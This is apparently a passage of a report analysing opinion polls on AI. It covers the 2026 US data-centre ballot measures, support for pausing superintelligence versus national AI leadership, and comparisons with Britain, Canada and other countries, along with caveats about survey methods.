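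It is hard to argue that caution about AI comes mainly from ignorance, because people who scored higher on the quiz tended to be more cautious. The quiz results don't prove, however, that learning about AI makes people cautious.

### Political weight in 2026

Voting is another test of how strongly people hold their views, because those who care deeply about an issue may choose candidates on it. AI featured in the November 2026 midterm elections mostly through data centres. In an October NBC News poll, only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). More voters chose the cost of living than any other issue.

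CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in exit polls, though not the most important issue. This is compatible with the finding above because a voter can name only one most important issue but can call any number of issues a major factor. For the same reason, the 77% who told Fox News that AI regulation was urgent might have ranked many other problems ahead of it.

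Local results suggest that people hold these views strongly. Reason counted 41 ballot measures related to data centres, most of them proposing bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning, and opponents of data centres won all but two. Opposition had less effect on which party people voted for. CBS News found that most Republican voters also opposed a data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Democrats who advertised on the issue tended to do worse than those who did not.

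Reason, a magazine that supports data centres, suggests that Democrats gained little from the issue because Republican candidates had also turned against data centres. Voters can't reward a candidate for a position that both sides share. That would explain the weak effect on party choice even if voters cared about the issue.

None of this measures how much people care about superintelligence. According to Reason, voters' main worry about data centres is higher electricity prices, and a town can reject one without affecting what AI companies build elsewhere. But CBS News found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were more opposed to having a data centre nearby, so some wider concern about AI probably contributed to the opposition.

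People who want a pause also have no obvious party to vote for. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's September survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

### Whether weak views explain the puzzle

Americans seem to hold their support for national leadership in AI less strongly than their desire for caution. Leadership ranks lower when people rate several goals together, fewer people give it the strongest answer, and a third of the public does not know who is ahead. Still, a substantial minority cares about it a great deal. It is less clear whether people feel more strongly about pausing superintelligence than about leadership, because the best evidence of strong feeling concerns human control and regulation. People may feel strongly about those aims but not about a pause.

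Weakly held views could explain some of the apparent conflict, since majorities could then favor a pause when asked about danger and national leadership when asked about rivals. But FLI's poll suggests they are not the main cause. If they were, the people who know least about AI should be the most likely to hold both views. Yet about 47% of high scorers on the poll's AI quiz oppose building superhuman AI for now and also call competition a good reason to build it, compared with 26% of low scorers. These estimates assume that the two views are unrelated within each group. Unless the quiz was a very poor measure of knowledge, many of the people who hold both views are relatively well informed.

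When views are weakly held, any single percentage deserves less trust. The 16-point fall in the 2024 survey was about seven times the margin of error for a random sample of 2,000 people. A poll that finds 64% support for a pause may be accurate to within two or three points for the question as worded, but a public campaign against a pause could move support much further.

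## Whether the pattern appears outside the United States

Few countries have a realistic chance of leading the world in AI, so public opinion outside the United States can help test explanations for the American pattern. If Americans want to lead mainly because of rivalry with China, people in countries that can't come first should care less about leading. If the format of poll questions creates both majorities, the same formats should produce them in other countries too.

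A proper test needs one question about halting or slowing AI and another about national leadership in AI, both asked in the same country. Outside the United States, the surveys discussed here include published results on both questions only for Britain and Canada.

### British support for a ban

The campaign group ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit smarter-than-human AI, has worked with YouGov on two British polls. In October 2023, 60% supported an international treaty to ban such AI, according to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023). ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that YouGov interviewed 2,344 UK adults online on 16–17 January 2025 and that 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans.

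Britons supported the treaty and a prohibition that mentioned no treaty at the same rate, though the polls were 15 months apart. If they wanted restraint only when other countries joined in, the treaty should have been more popular. But Britons may need less reassurance about rivals than Americans do. In the four-outcome model, a country unlikely to win the race gives up less by pausing alone.

The 2025 poll also found 73% in favour of halting the "quick development" of superintelligence. That phrase could appeal to people who would accept slow development, which may explain why this proposal drew 13 points more support than the prohibition. ControlAI's summary doesn't give the full questions, so readers can't tell whether respondents saw any argument against either proposal.

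Britons and Americans have nearly the same views on superintelligence itself. In 2024 Public First asked people in both countries whether trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) reports that 21% of UK adults said yes, compared with 23% of Americans in Dupont and colleagues' report. Opposition to superintelligence evidently doesn't depend on living in a country that might build it first.

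### Britain's place in AI

The best evidence on British ambitions comes from a December 2025 survey of 2,911 adults, described in Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*. YouGov collected the data, and the report names the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, as a partner. The survey asked three randomly assigned groups how important it was for the United Kingdom to develop its own AI capabilities. One group read only that question, and the other two read an extra phrase about the United States or China.

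| Ending of the question | Extremely important | Very important | Total | Total including "moderately important" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 28% | 53% | 73% |
| "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" | 34% | 29% | 63% | 82% |
| "before China does" | 32% | 23% | 55% | 73% |

Mentioning dependence on the United States raised the total by ten points, while mentioning China raised it by only two. Diffusion's margin of error for the whole sample is 2.7 points, which implies a margin of about 6.6 points for the difference between two of the groups. The ten-point increase is therefore probably real, but the two-point increase could be due to chance.

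More people chose the highest and lowest ratings with the China wording, so Diffusion concludes that the wording polarised people. The evidence is thin. The seven-point rise in "extremely important" is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce, and the three-point rise in "not very important at all" is within the margin of error. The China wording did seem to affect people who had voted for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Their total rose from 50% to 70%, though this group was small.

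Britons' interest in having their own AI therefore seems to be more about independence than about beating China. Linda, a grandmother in Birmingham, said in one of Diffusion's focus groups that Americans build AI with "their own values, which may not be the same as ours".

In the same survey, 65% of Britons said AI was developing too fast, close to the 64% of Americans who said so in AP-NORC's September 2026 poll. Diffusion's three groups were random, so about 65% of each probably held this view. If so, at least 18% of the group that read no extra phrase both thought AI was developing too fast and considered British AI extremely or very important (65% + 53% − 100%). In the group that read about dependence on the United States, the minimum is 28%.

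The American combination of caution and national ambition also exists in Britain, but the British ambition is more modest and conflicts less with a pause.

### Falling behind for the sake of safety

Public First asked about both views in six countries for the news organisation POLITICO on 13–15 September 2026. It surveyed more than 2,000 people in each country, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian-language news report. Respondents could say either that AI is already good enough and further development should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because more powerful AI would bring significant benefits.

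Support for the pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, with Canada, France, Spain and the United States in between. Only Britain exceeded 50%, by less than the margin of error. Between 31% and 40% wanted development to continue. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the poll, nonetheless describes these results as a majority for suspending development.

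Britons supported the pause in POLITICO's question less than they supported ControlAI's proposals. This fits the American evidence that support falls when a question offers an alternative. It also fits the evidence that people are less willing to halt AI in general than to halt superintelligence, since POLITICO's question covered all further AI development.

The poll also found that 53% of respondents in both Britain and Canada would put AI safety first even if their country fell behind and lost a technological advantage to others. By contrast, Digi24 reports that almost half of Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 said the United States should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Yet 44% of Trump voters favoured a pause, compared with 40% who wanted to continue. The Trump voters who favoured a pause could be entirely different people from those who said the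 country should not fall behind.

Digi24 does not give a figure for all Americans on falling behind, so its report can't be used to measure how much they differ from Britons and Canadians. In Public First's 2024 study, only 35% of Americans chose responsible development if it meant countries like China taking the lead. That is 18 points below the British and Canadian figure, but the question was different and Americans have become more worried about AI since then.

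People in many other countries also prefer regulation to speed when asked to choose. YouGov researchers English, Posthofen and colleagues drew on surveys of almost 25,000 people in 12 countries. Respondents chose between effective regulation, even if it slowed AI, and letting companies develop AI freely with less regulation. Support for regulation ranged from 55% in Romania to 78% in Britain, and was 71% in the United States. Fewer than a quarter of respondents in each country chose free development.

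Spain had the most favourable opinion of AI in the study, yet 73% of Spaniards chose regulation. Liking the technology doesn't seem to stop people from wanting limits on it. The question didn't mention other countries, so the result can't show whether people would accept falling behind them in AI.

Another question in English and colleagues' study did present a trade-off. It asked people outside the United States whether their governments should regulate large technology companies even if this annoyed President Trump. In Britain, 75% said yes and 9% preferred a lighter approach, compared with 43% and 29% in Romania. The researchers acknowledge that Trump's unpopularity may have made people more willing to annoy him. People might be less willing to give up a commercial or military advantage.

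### Who people think is ahead

Public First's largest recent study covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. The South China Morning Post's *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (2026) reports that people in 11 of those countries thought China was ahead of the United States. The exceptions were Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States, according to Futurism.

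At least 40% of people in Britain, Canada and France thought China was ahead in AI, according to Flanders-China's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. This may help explain why the words "before China does" had so little effect in Britain, because people who think China has already overtaken the United States may see little hope of Britain overtaking China.

The question measured who people think is winning, so it doesn't show whether they want their own country to win. GZERO Media (2026) also reports that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, but people can be concerned about AI without supporting a slowdown. These results can't show whether the American pattern exists in the other 14 countries.

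### Countries where a question is missing

The table shows which of the two questions has published results in each country.

| Country | Halting or slowing AI | National leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 51% for a pause; 65% say AI is developing too fast | 53% would fall behind for safety; 53–63% call British AI extremely or very important |
| Canada | 45–51% for a pause | 53% would fall behind for safety |
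| France, Germany and Spain | 45–51% for a pause | No separate figures |
| Japan and India | Missing | Only which country people think is ahead |
| South Korea | Only support for a regulator | Missing |
| China | Missing | Missing |

*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports that in spring 2024, about 60% of South Koreans wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI, as did majorities in the ten other countries surveyed. Regulation is a much smaller step than a halt. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries, but its subjects are awareness of AI, concern or excitement about it, and trust in governments to regulate it.

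China would be an especially useful case because its citizens can realistically hope their country will lead in AI. Flanders-China notes that Public First did not run its 15-country poll in China. Foreign organisations must get official approval for social surveys in mainland China and use licensed agencies, which makes politically sensitive questions hard to ask.

Chinese respondents may also hide opinions that conflict with government policy. In 2024 the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported that over 90% of their Chinese respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly. In list experiments, which give respondents more anonymity, support was between 50% and 70%.

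In a list experiment, half the sample sees several harmless statements and the other half sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. Respondents say only how many they agree with. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody has revealed their own answer to it.

The Chinese government has aimed since 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. People in China who were asked directly about national leadership or a halt would therefore be saying whether they agree with official policy. Fear of giving the wrong answer would probably make leadership look more popular than it is and a halt less popular.

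### Why comparisons between countries are fragile

Small differences between countries may come from the survey rather than from opinion. Yes-saying, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, varies by country. In 2004 Hester van Herk, Ype Poortinga and Theo Verhallen found more of it in Greece, Italy and Spain than in Britain, France and Germany. If 5% of one country's sample and 20% of another's agreed with every statement, and half of everyone else favoured a pause, a question asking people whether they agree with a pause would show 53% support in the first country and 60% in the second. POLITICO's question about a pause largely avoids this problem because it did not ask people whether they agreed with a statement.

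Translation can also change how strong a proposal sounds. Digi24's Romanian article uses words for both "suspension" and "pause" to describe the same result. In a questionnaire, the choice between them could affect the answers, because a suspension may sound more official and less temporary.

Leadership is even harder to compare across countries. Americans asked about it probably think of first place in the world. A French person may think of first place in Europe, where Digi24 describes the French company Mistral as the strongest competitor to the leading developers. Many Britons seem to care more about not depending on American companies. Surveys in these countries could therefore find the same level of support for "leadership" even though respondents want different things.

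The format of a question can affect answers about AI risk far more than the respondent's nationality does. In summer 2025 YouGov asked people in nine countries to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and an average of 13% included robots or AI. When Public First asked people in six countries to rate the risk that AI would destroy humanity, 55–65% called it at least moderate. Alarm about AI grew between the two surveys, but much of the gap probably arose because Public First's respondents could rate AI as a risk without ranking it above nuclear war or climate change.

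Two polls of Americans about who is ahead in AI also gave very different results. Futurism reports that 51% told Public First that the United States was leading, while Pew found 12% in June 2026. Pew also offered the option "about equal", but too few people chose it to explain the whole difference. If poll results can differ this much within one country, a gap of five or ten points between countries is weak evidence of a national difference.

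### Which explanations the comparison supports

The comparison gives some support to the idea that people want two different things, though it doesn't favour a single explanation. Britons want their country to have its own AI, and most also think AI is developing too fast. Since few of them can expect Britain to lead the world, they probably want national AI more for useful technology and independence than to win a race to superintelligence. Americans could make a similar distinction, but the British results can't show that they do.

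The trade-off explanation also fits British opinion. A majority in Britain calls national AI very important when asked about it without a trade-off, but a majority would accept falling behind when asked to weigh progress against safety. Americans gave less consistent answers to questions about losing the lead, perhaps because the United States is ahead.

Rivalry with China explains less of the British pattern, since mentioning China barely changed the overall result, but it could still matter a great deal in the United States. Question format partly explains the size of the majorities. However, people's tendency to agree with survey statements can't explain caution in general, because most people in each of the 12 countries YouGov surveyed chose regulation over free development.

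Opinion in continental Europe may be less settled than in Britain or the United States. Dessewffy (2026), in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, reports that 41–45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. Some may have judged the benefits and harms equal. Others may be undecided, and a campaign for either a pause or national leadership could still win them over.
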